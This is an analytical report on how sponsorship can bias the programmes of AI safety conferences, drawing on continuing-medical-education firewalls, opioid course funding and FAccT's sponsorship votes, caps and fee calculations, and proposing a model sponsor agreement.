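The change from "control" to "influence or involvement" matters most for topic bias. ACCME told two senators that a company could name the subject of a course, such as the treatment of a particular disease, without controlling its content. The senators pointed out in a letter that this let companies put their money where it was likely to help sales (Senate Finance Committee, *Baucus, Grassley continue work for independence of continuing medical education*, 2007). The 2020 wording appears to bar companies from naming the subject, since choosing a subject is part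 of planning. But a company can still choose which of the proposals it receives from providers to fund, based on their subjects.

The standards bar company employees from planning or teaching courses related to their employer's business, with three exceptions. Employees may cover subjects unrelated to that business, present basic research or research methods without recommending treatments, and show doctors how to use a device safely without advising whether to use it.

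At the San Diego Alignment Workshop, a similar rule would have let speakers from AI companies explain a method for testing models but not say whether regulators should rely on it. Such a rule is too strict for most AI safety conferences, because audiences gain from hearing company staff defend their views in public. The American Medical Association has a milder rule that would be easier to adopt, under which organisers choosing between two similarly qualified experts prefer the one without a financial interest in the subject.

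A firewall also needs a definition of the companies it keeps out. ACCME's definition covers those whose main business is making or selling healthcare products used by or on patients. It leaves out vendors of electronic health records, although *Commercial Interests in Continuing Medical Education* argued that events involving these vendors could affect which systems hospitals buy. It also leaves out software developers in general, so an AI conference that copied it would exclude almost no companies. A better definition would cover AI developers, their large investors, and the companies that sell them chips and computing power.

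Enforcement was weak when the senators looked into it. ACCME reviewed each provider every two, four or six years, mainly by reading its self-report, interviewing its staff and checking its files on about 15 activities, such as courses. The reviewers did not attend lectures or watch recordings. A provider generally passed if 80 per cent of the activities complied, so three of the 15 could break a rule. If a provider broke a rule in one activity out of ten, reviewers who picked 15 at random would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding four or more breaches, even if every breach showed up in the files.

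Even so, ACCME found that 18 of the 76 providers it reviewed in 2005 and 2006 had broken at least one standard. In one case a company had helped choose the speakers. Penalties were slow, and a provider could keep its accreditation for up to nine years after the offending course. The senators also noted that the reviews would probably miss providers who voluntarily favoured a sponsor's products, a practice that did not necessarily break the rules.

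These figures are old, and ACCME may check more closely now. McMahon (2021), in *Changes to the Standards for Integrity and Independence in Continuing Medical Education*, says that ACCME has a committee that examines complaints about content. ACCME planned to enforce the 2020 standards through its existing system of audits and remedies.

### Whether firewalls change the content

McMahon, who was ACCME's chief executive, wrote that the standards seemed to have prevented commercial bias, citing Steinman and colleagues' survey of what attendees noticed and a literature review that ACCME paid Cervero and Gaines to write. Both address whether courses with company support differ from courses without it, but neither compares what courses taught before and after a standard came into force, which would be a much better test of the standard.

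The most direct evidence for firewalls is that the Pri-Med course that a faculty committee planned with company money covered a wider range of topics. Bowman, however, found slant at a university that already had guidelines against it. Both findings would make sense if firewalls widen the range of topics but have less effect on how speakers treat them. But both studies are small, and the university's guidelines may just have been weaker than Pri-Med's arrangement.

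Nobody appears to have measured a firewall's effect at an AI conference, which would take a count of topics before and after the rule.

### How money gets round a firewall

The drug company Mallinckrodt once sold nearly 40 per cent of prescription opioids in the United States. Lawsuits over the opioid crisis later made more than 1.4 million of its records public. *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions* (Bernisson and Sismondo, 2024) identifies 876 contracts among them for producing or spreading medical research and opinion.

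One of Mallinckrodt's largest education grants was $2.5 million to Global Education Group, a firm that organises medical courses, for a programme on managing the risks of opioids. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told manufacturers to address these risks. The manager responsible for medical education listed some informal goals, one of which was to "improve patient outcomes through education on higher doses". Others were to strengthen Mallinckrodt's credibility with the FDA as a company that cared about safe prescribing, and to improve its reputation with leading doctors, patient groups and medical societies.

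Bernisson and Sismondo do not report what the course taught, so the grant is evidence of the company's motives and not of bias in the teaching. Still, promoting higher doses is an odd goal for a course on risk. Mallinckrodt could have gained credibility with the regulator, another of its goals, by paying for an excellent course and leaving the teachers alone. A firewall can't take away that benefit and may well increase it. An AI company could likewise sponsor a safety conference to impress regulators, without caring much what anybody says there.

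The subject also suited the company, because a course on managing the risks of opioids assumes that doctors will keep prescribing them. A sponsor can get this framing of risk just by choosing which course to fund.

Firms such as Global Education Group make firewalls harder to enforce. A rule that applies to the sponsor may not apply to the firm it hires, even though that firm depends on the sponsor for its next contract. In 2013 Mallinckrodt hired another firm, Synchrony, to prepare six abstracts for the following year's meeting of the American Pharmacists Association. All six supported a drug Mallinckrodt was about to launch. Five already had titles, but none had an author. The meeting's reviewers would presumably have seen the names of whichever researchers eventually signed the abstracts, so a rule against sponsors choosing talks would not have helped.

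The publisher Elsevier and a partner also offered to run a session for Mallinckrodt at a 2013 meeting of headache specialists, turn the recording into an online course and post the proceedings to 9,000 doctors. It isn't clear whether Mallinckrodt accepted, but the offer shows that a conference session can be part of a much larger publicity campaign.

Outsiders rarely discover a sponsor's influence over a programme by reading the conference's paperwork. The drug company Warner-Lambert paid $430 million in 2004 to settle claims that it had illegally promoted an epilepsy drug. In that case, which began because employees reported the company, the government alleged that Warner-Lambert had paid for supposedly independent courses while having extensive input into their speakers and content.

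### Opioid courses to a regulator's blueprint

In 2012 the FDA required the makers of long-acting opioids to pay for courses on safe prescribing. The companies paid jointly, other organisations did the teaching, and the FDA wrote a blueprint of what the courses had to cover. The sponsors could not choose the subjects, which made this a much stronger safeguard than any conference is likely to have.

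For a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Heyward, Olson and colleagues (2019) used a freedom of information request to obtain 9,739 pages about the scheme. The FDA checked a random sample of at least a tenth of the courses each year. Between 69 and 90 per cent of the sampled courses met every requirement, depending on the year. The rest had failed to disclose company funding or to resolve conflicts of interest, but followed the blueprint closely. The companies argued that the lapses had not materially changed what the courses taught.

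The courses reached fewer doctors than planned. The FDA wanted 60 per cent of the 320,000 people who prescribed these drugs to take one by 2016, and 27.6 per cent did. In a survey four years into the scheme, people who had taken a course averaged 85 per cent on questions about opioid risks, compared with 80 per cent for a comparison group. That difference means little, since only about 3 per cent of the people invited gave complete answers and a third of the comparison group said they had also taken a course.

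Prescribing of long-acting opioids fell slowly, but the decline began before the courses. The FDA had asked for studies that followed doctors' prescribing and their patients after the training, but the companies had not done them by 2017. HHS OIG's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, a government review, described the strategies' effectiveness as uncertain.

In a later study, *Increase your Confidence in Opioid Prescribing*, Goodwin, Lim and colleagues (2021) examined whether the messages in the courses were consistent with the FDA's aim of reducing serious harm. According to a summary by PharmedOut, a project critical of drug marketing, the researchers found that the courses misrepresented evidence and might increase prescribing. The summary is not neutral, because Fugh-Berman, one of the researchers, is associated with PharmedOut. But the findings need not contradict the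 audits, because a course can cover every item in a blueprint and still give a one-sided account of some of them. A list of compulsory topics therefore protects much better against bias in which topics are covered than against bias in how they are presented.

Joint funding has a similar limit. Boston University runs an opioid course on a single grant from the opioid companies as a group, so its lecturers have no particular reason to prefer one company's pill. But all the companies gain if doctors prescribe more opioids, and pooling their money does not remove that shared interest. A general fund made up of gifts from five AI developers would likewise discourage favouritism towards one developer's model, but the organisers might still hesitate to schedule a talk in favour of halting AI development.

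### FAccT's rules as a model

Among AI conferences, FAccT has the most useful sponsorship rules to copy. Its 2021 *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* denied sponsors any say over papers, tutorials, invited speakers, programme committees and prizes. It put all sponsors' money into a general fund and offered them no reserved places on the programme.

FAccT's current policy also keeps sponsors out of decisions about CRAFT, its track for critical and activist work, and "any other part of the conference organization or content". This general wording is useful because it covers the new kinds of session that sponsors and organisers keep inventing. FAccT also declines to support events where sponsors recruit staff or promote their brands, though its policy on events held alongside the conference is under review. Sponsors may contact attendees who have opted in to a database, but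 FAccT asks them not to use it to invite selected attendees to exclusive parties.

Other conferences allow sponsors more involvement. The NeurIPS Expo lets its highest-paying exhibitors give talks solely because they paid, but keeps those talks in a labelled section. EAAMO invites sponsors to propose topics, which FAccT's rules don't allow. The Technical AI Safety Conference has given sponsors a place in its opening session. It may also share attendees' details with sponsors unless attendees opt out, whereas FAccT and ACCME require consent first. Princeton CITP lists ACL among the conferences with a published sponsorship or conflict-of-interest policy, but quotes no rule on content from that policy.

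FAccT has looser travel rules than ACCME, which forbids providers to spend company money on individual attendees' travel. FAccT uses its general fund to help students and people from civil society attend. This seems right for AI safety conferences, because the people it helps often have the least money and the fewest ties to industry. The risk is that sponsors will pick the recipients. The *Policy for Commercial Support* for courses at the US National Institutes of Health addresses this by letting only the student's institution or the course organiser choose who receives a scholarship.

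### A model sponsor agreement

The agreement below combines rules from FAccT and ACCME with some additions to deal with intermediaries and with organisers' fear of losing money.

1. The sponsor will give the conference [amount or description of services] by [a date before programme selection begins]. "The sponsor" includes its parent company, its subsidiaries and anyone acting for them.
2. The organisers will put all money into a general fund and will alone decide how to spend it. The sponsor will not pay speakers or attendees to take part, apart from its own staff.
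3. The sponsor will not propose or comment on topics, speakers, papers, prizes or committee members, and the organisers will not ask it to.
4. The sponsor will receive only the benefits listed in this agreement, which do not include a place on the programme. Its staff may submit work through the open call on the same terms as everyone else.
5. The sponsor will tell the organisers about any money it gives to others for sessions, submissions or side events connected with the conference.
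6. The sponsor will not promote products or recruit staff in a session room, and will label any event of its own as separate from the programme.
7. The organisers will give the sponsor an attendee's details only with that person's consent.
8. The sponsor will not withhold or reclaim money because of anything on the programme.
9. The organisers may publish this agreement, including the amount, and will publish an account of how they spent the general fund.

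Clause 5 is the hardest to enforce because the organisers have to rely on the sponsor's honesty. It is still worth including, since a company that hid a payment would then be breaking a contract. Clause 8 protects this year's money but can't make the sponsor give again next year. Employees of the sponsor who sit on the programme committee need a separate rule, because clause 3 would otherwise stop them doing their job.

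Someone also has to check that people keep to the agreement. Organisers can log every conversation with a sponsor about the programme and show the log to someone outside the conference. That person should also attend some sessions, which ACCME's reviewers did not do. Following the FDA's example of checking a random tenth would mean attending 12 sessions at a meeting with 120.

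## Capping, refusing and replacing company money

A firewall can't stop organisers from worrying about next year's company money. They will feel less pressure if they need less of it, but taking less means higher fees, fewer travel grants or another funder with its own preferences.

### Limits on drug companies' access to doctors

Researchers have not measured what happens to a medical conference when its sponsors leave. The closest well-measured reform concerns drug companies' access to doctors and trainees, which many American medical schools and hospitals have restricted since the early 2000s. Scheffer, Guy-Coichard and colleagues (2017) report in *Conflict of Interest Policies at French Medical Schools* that nearly every American medical school got the lowest grade on a student association's scorecard of such policies in 2007, and that two-thirds got one of the top two grades by 2015.

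Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, studied 19 teaching hospitals that restricted visits by drug companies' sales staff between 2006 and 2012. They compared 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors under no such policy. Before the restrictions, a drug promoted by sales staff averaged 19.3 per cent of the prescriptions in its class. Afterwards that share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), about 9 per cent of its former level. Unpromoted drugs gained share, and more than 95 per cent of them were generics, according to Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns* (2017).

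The effect depended on how complete the rules were. Eleven of the hospitals limited gifts, restricted sales staff's access to the building and had a way to enforce both rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those eleven, but at only one of the other eight hospitals, which each lacked at least one of these elements. If completeness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. Hospitals with thorough rules may also have had managers who cared more about the problem, so the rules may not explain the whole difference, but incomplete rules do seem to have achieved little. Lexchin adds that policies only work if people know about them, and that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at two Californian universities could describe their own.

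Two studies from 2013 looked at doctors who had trained under restrictions. In *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, King, Essick and colleagues examined what graduates of 14 medical schools that had limited gifts by 2004 prescribed in 2008 and 2009. They compared people who graduated before and after each policy began, and used graduates of 20 schools that had no policy until 2008 to allow for changes over time. Studying under a policy cut the odds of choosing a new stimulant over older ones by 56 per cent and a new antipsychotic by 75 per cent, but had no significant effect on the odds of choosing a new antidepressant.

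The data behind these large effects are thin. Only 102 doctors in the study prescribed the antipsychotic. The stimulant's share of prescriptions was 7.4 per cent among doctors who graduated before the policies and 5.9 per cent among those who graduated after. At the comparison schools, it was 8.3 per cent for earlier graduates and 9.1 per cent for later ones. These raw figures imply a cut of about 29 per cent in the odds of prescribing the stimulant. The rest of the 56 per cent cut comes from statistical adjustments for differences between the doctors, such as their specialties.

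*Effects of Conflict-of-Interest Policies in Psychiatry Residency on Antidepressant Prescribing* (Epstein, Asch and Barry, 2013) compares 1,652 psychiatrists from 162 training programmes who finished their specialist training either in 2001, before these policies, or in 2008. The 2008 group prescribed heavily promoted antidepressants less often whichever programme they came from, but the drop was 4.3 percentage points larger among graduates of the strictest programmes than among graduates of the most lenient.

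*Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten American studies of painkiller prescribing. Only one, by Eisenberg and colleagues, tested restrictions. It followed 47,190 prescribers at 85 teaching hospitals from 2013 to 2016. Hospitals that adopted all four of the rules it examined (on gifts and meals, paid speaking and consulting, sales visits, and disclosure) saw the volume of opioids prescribed fall by 8.8 per cent. Those that adopted at least three saw a fall of 3.0 per cent. This fits Larkin and colleagues' finding about complete rules, although Eisenberg and colleagues did not check whether the hospitals enforced theirs.

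All four studies tested packages of rules, mostly about gifts and sales visits. Epstein and colleagues graded programmes on ten kinds of rule, including rules on continuing medical education and travel, and could not separate the effect of either from the rest. Conference organisers therefore can't conclude that refusing a sponsor would change their conference's programme by a similar percentage. The studies do make it more believable that company influence shrinks when companies lose access, and they suggest that a conference which refuses sponsorship but lets the same companies pay for side events and speakers' flights may see little benefit.

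Restrictions can also keep out useful information. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that doctors in places with such rules took up new medicines less often and more slowly. Whether that is good depends on whether the new drugs are better or just more expensive. An editorial published with Larkin and colleagues' study warned that hospitals had not replaced the teaching about new drugs that doctors got from sales staff. An AI safety conference can avoid most of this problem, because it can turn down a company's money and still invite its engineers to speak.

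### The fall in company funding of medical courses

Companies' share of the income from American medical courses fell from 62 per cent in 2004 to 49 per cent in 2010, according to Tabas and Baron (2012), in *Commercial funding of accredited continuing medical education*. Flynn, Hebert and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Social Media to Promote Evidence-Based Continuing Medical Education*, put it at 25 per cent in 2014. Tabas and Baron included advertising and exhibition fees, but Flynn and colleagues appear to have left them out, so the companies' share may not have fallen by well over half in ten years, as the figures suggest when read as one series.

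ACCME's 2011 report and ACCME's 2025 report allow a fairer comparison.

| Year | Commercial support | Advertising and exhibitions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 49% | 10% | 59% |
| 2010 | 36% | 12% | 48% |
| 2015 | 28% | 16% | 44% |
| 2025 | 22% | 22% | 44% |

Even this series has breaks. Until 2010 course providers counted the value of equipment, rooms and other gifts in kind as commercial support, but since 2011 they have counted only money, which exaggerates the fall. Total income used to include what a provider received from its parent organisation, but the 2025 report has no such category, which probably makes the companies' recent share look larger than it would have under the old method.

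Commercial support has clearly fallen as a share of income, but the combined share from commercial support, exhibition stands and advertising has hardly changed since 2015. Together they brought in $1.53 billion in 2007 and $1.69 billion in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. These totals can't show whether the same companies moved their money from grants to stands. Still, an organiser who caps sponsorship should count stands and advertising under the cap, because companies may otherwise move their money there.

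It is hard to tell whether the loss of company money closed courses. Between 2007 and 2010, annual commercial support fell by $403 million, while income from other sources rose by only $88 million. The number of courses and other activities fell by 21 per cent and the hours of teaching by 12 per cent, but the financial crisis happened in the same years, and a new ACCME reporting system changed how providers counted their activities in 2010. Doctors' attendances rose from 11.4 million to 13.8 million. By 2025 there were almost twice as many activities as in 2010, so others eventually replaced any courses that closed.

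Nobody seems to have checked whether the subjects taught changed, which is the result that would matter most to an AI safety conference. ACCME's reports give each activity's format, hours and attendance, but not its topic, so they can't show whether sessions on diet replaced sessions on drugs. In the 2025 figures, only 7 per cent of activities had commercial support, which suggests that most medical education can manage without direct grants from companies. But those activities accounted for 22 per cent of doctors' attendances, so companies tend to pay for the ones with large audiences.

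### What attendees say they would pay

People who dislike company money aren't always willing to pay to remove it. *Industry-supported CME offers potential for bias, study says* (Krupa, 2011) describes a 2009 survey by Tabas and colleagues of 770 doctors and other health professionals at courses in five cities. Nearly 90 per cent thought that company support created a potential for bias, but only 42 per cent would pay higher fees to reduce or end that support, and only 15 per cent would abolish it. Of the 370 doctors who answered a question about whether courses needed the money, 56 per cent said yes.

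The 42 per cent figure may be too high. Krupa reports that 85 per cent of respondents significantly underestimated what a course costs to run, so some of those who agreed to pay more may have had a small increase in mind. The figure could also be too low for AI safety conferences, whose attendees might care more about independence or have employers who pay. Murray Kopelow, then head of ACCME, objected that respondents did not seem to know about the rules that already limited companies' influence. An organiser who asks attendees this question should describe the existing safeguards and state the fee they would pay without sponsors.

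### FAccT's votes on sponsors

FAccT has gone further than most AI conferences in turning companies away. In early 2021 its executive committee suspended Google as a sponsor, the technology news site VentureBeat reported. Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, one of FAccT's founders, three months earlier, and Margaret Mitchell, a co-chair of that year's programme, about a week before the announcement. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run FAccT's sponsorship, said the committee thought Google's sponsorship would not be in the community's best interests. He did not accuse Google of interfering with the programme.

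For the 2022 meeting, the larger steering committee voted on sponsors and rejected Google and Meta. It accepted Amazon, Microsoft and DeepMind, which has the same owner as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the committee might be rejecting only companies that had recently been in the news, even though the ones it accepted had much in common with them. Under that approach, a company could keep sponsoring the conference no matter how much influence it had, as long as it avoided scandals such as publicly mistreating its own researchers.

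The refusals were mainly about FAccT's reputation and its members' willingness to attend, which are fair reasons to turn down a sponsor but have little to do with topic bias. Google's staff also kept their places in the organisation. Barocas and Hildebrandt's 2023 review lists a Google employee among the six members of the executive committee, who must declare that they act as individuals and take no instructions from employers. But refusing sponsorship does not change who the organisers are or what they think is worth discussing.

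### Who votes

Barocas and Hildebrandt found that 18 of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. To reject a sponsor, at least 37 members had to vote, and most of those who expressed a preference had to vote against it. If exactly 37 voted and the 18 with company ties all supported the sponsor, the other 19 would all have had to vote against it to reject it.

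There is no sign that members voted as a bloc, and the committee rejected two of the largest technology companies. Some of the 18 might have been glad to see a rival of their employer turned away. For that reason, Barocas and Hildebrandt proposed that members should not vote on a company that employs or funds them, or on its direct competitors.

Their proposal could make a quorum harder to reach. If all 18 stood aside and the quorum stayed at 37, more than two-thirds of the remaining 54 members would have to vote. When too few do, the decision passes to the executive committee, where two of the six members had company ties. A conference that adopts this rule should apply it to both committees and set the quorum as a share of the members allowed to vote.

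### The 20 per cent cap

Barocas and Hildebrandt also proposed that no sponsor should provide more than 20 per cent of the sponsorship money. They chose that figure because it was roughly the largest share any sponsor had given in 2022. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate had each given 20.5 per cent that year, slightly over the proposed limit.

Cutting each gift from $75,000 to $73,000, which is 20 per cent of the $365,000 total, would not have been enough, because the total would have fallen too. The other six sponsors gave $65,000 between them. If the four largest each gave *x*, the cap would require:

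*x* ≤ 0.20 × (4*x* + $65,000)

Under a 20 per cent cap, the most each of the four could have given is $65,000, so FAccT would have lost $40,000. It could instead have found one more sponsor willing to give $10,000. That would have raised the total to $375,000, and each of the four could still have given $75,000, exactly 20 per cent, so the cap would hardly have reduced FAccT's dependence on any of them.

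A cap on each company's share of sponsorship also has odd results at other conferences. Five AI developers could split the entire cost of a meeting equally and still comply. A meeting that covered nearly all its costs from fees and took $5,000 from a single company would break the rule, because that company would provide all the sponsorship. A better rule would cap each sponsor's share of the conference's total costs and count companies with the same owner as one sponsor.

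No sponsor should give more than the organisers could save or draw from reserves at short notice. If the largest sponsor withdrew a month beforehand, the meeting should still be able to go ahead without dropping anything important. FAccT could have survived the loss of $75,000 in 2022 by serving less food, since catering cost $130,000, but a small workshop that relies on one company for its venue could not survive that company's withdrawal.

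Barocas and Hildebrandt also suggested that companies combined should ideally provide less sponsorship than other funders, but doubted that this was possible. In 2022 companies gave FAccT $260,000 and foundations gave $105,000. To meet the target with the same foundation money, the conference would have had to give up more than $155,000 from companies. This limit would do much more than the 20 per cent cap to protect the programme from interests that AI companies share.

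### What FAccT adopted

The proposals still needed the steering committee's approval in August 2023. Three years later, the sponsorship policy on FAccT's website contained some of them.

| Proposal in 2023 | In FAccT's policy in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| No sponsor gives more than 20 per cent of sponsorship | No |
| Registration fees cover the essential costs | No |
| Members do not vote on their employers, their funders or direct competitors of either | No |
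| Two objections are enough to force a vote on any sponsor | Yes |
| Accepting money does not imply endorsement | Yes |
| The conference publishes its budget, with each sponsor's amount | Partly: organisers share budget details at a meeting and on the conference's Slack |

FAccT may follow some of the missing rules without having written them into this policy, and the policy's examples of how it spends the money date from 2022 and 2023. But the written policy adopts the proposals that cost nothing and omits those that would have limited FAccT's income or its members' votes. The change to voting also made it easier to accept new sponsors, because every new sponsor faced a vote before the review and now one does only if two members object.

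### Choosing between similar companies

A conference that refuses some companies has to explain why it accepts others. Barocas and Hildebrandt decided against writing detailed criteria, partly because any list would wrongly exclude some companies and miss others. They also feared that a company that met detailed criteria would advertise the fact. They mention a conference on computer science and law that considered whether a sponsor's products or customers should disqualify it, and how to treat general-purpose tools such as office software, but never decided.

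Organisers who judge each sponsor separately have to decide quickly and in public if they wait for a scandal, and will find it hard to treat the next company the same way. According to VentureBeat, NeurIPS promised to revise its sponsorship policy after reports that Huawei, one of its sponsors, had made a system for the Chinese authorities to detect Uighur Muslims.

For an AI safety conference, the simplest consistent rule is to refuse money from all AI developers, their large investors, and their suppliers of chips and computing power. Nobody has to judge which developer behaves best. The rule would have cost FAccT most or all of its company money in 2022. NeurIPS would have kept its sponsorship from trading firms, which use it to hire people, but a small safety meeting may have few attendees those firms want. A conference that can't afford to refuse a whole category is probably better off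 capping each company's contribution and industry's total than voting on each company's character.

### The fee that would replace company money

FAccT's 2022 accounts show what a complete refusal might cost. Registration fees brought in $187,000, and companies gave $260,000. If everything else stayed the same, fees would have had to raise $447,000:

new fee = old fee × ($187,000 + $260,000) / $187,000 ≈ old fee × 2.39

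The table applies this to an invented fee of $300 and tries some variations.

| Plan | Fees must raise | Multiple of the old fee | A $300 fee becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the company money | $447,000 | 2.39 | $717 |
| Replace it all, but a tenth of paying attendees stay away | $447,000 | 2.66 | $797 |
| Drop catering and replace the rest | $317,000 | 1.70 | $509 |
| Replace the company money and the ACM's one-off gift of $223,000 | $670,000 | 3.58 | $1,075 |

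Cutting all of the $190,000 that FAccT spent on travel and accessibility would still have left a gap of $70,000, and could have narrowed the discussion by keeping students and campaigners away. A conference that refuses company money should therefore give travel grants priority over lunches.

Charging company employees more is a promising compromise. Suppose a third of paying attendees worked for companies and everyone else continued to pay $300. The company rate would have to be about $1,550 to replace the $260,000 that companies gave as sponsors, or about $930 if the organisers also dropped catering. The money would still come from companies, but in many small payments that buy only a seat, and no single manager could withdraw it all. Barocas and Hildebrandt warn that high fees may put off people from industry, especially when employers are cutting travel budgets. Organisers would be sensible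 to raise the company rate over several years and watch who stops coming.

### Foundations and other funders

Foundations are the obvious substitute for companies, and FAccT's executive committee asked Barocas and Hildebrandt to consider relying on foundations alone. Based on the 2022 figures, foundations would have had to give about three and a half times as much as they did. They also require more paperwork than companies do, and volunteers have to do it. Another objection is that an academic conference would compete for grants with civil society groups that work directly with people harmed by AI, and those groups often can't turn to industry for money.

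Experience in medicine suggests that donors are unlikely to replace company money. In 2025 American medical courses got 54 per cent of their income from registration fees, and only about 1 per cent each from private donations and government grants. Donations were lower in dollars than ten years earlier. Public grants for computer science conferences also tend to be small. The US National Science Foundation usually gave up to $25,000, and FAccT would have needed eleven grants of that size to replace its company sponsors.

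Foundation money may also come from the technology industry. Good Ventures, which paid for the workshop on AI governance at a machine learning conference in 2025, gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A conference could refuse money from Facebook's owner, Meta, and accept money that Moskovitz made there without being inconsistent, because Meta's managers can't stop a Good Ventures grant and a foundation has no product to sell. But a foundation that still owns a large stake in an AI developer loses money if the developer does badly, so a conference should ask about such stakes and count any foundation that has one as part of the industry.

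A foundation with no such shares may still favour some risks over others, and organisers who depend on it have reason to please it. Barocas and Hildebrandt's cap covers foundations for this reason and would have applied to Luminate as it did to Amazon. Two or three foundations with different priorities are safer than one, even if each gives less.

An organiser who turns down a sponsorship could suggest that the company support AI safety in another way, such as by paying for interpretability research. Some companies would be just as willing to do this. It would keep their money out of the conference budget, although the research they paid for might well appear on the programme a few years later.

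Organisers can also make the meeting cheaper. If a university had lent FAccT suitable rooms in 2022, the saving would have equalled more than a third of what the companies gave. The university's own donors may include AI companies, but their link to the programme would be indirect, and deans seldom ask to see the list of speakers when they lend rooms.
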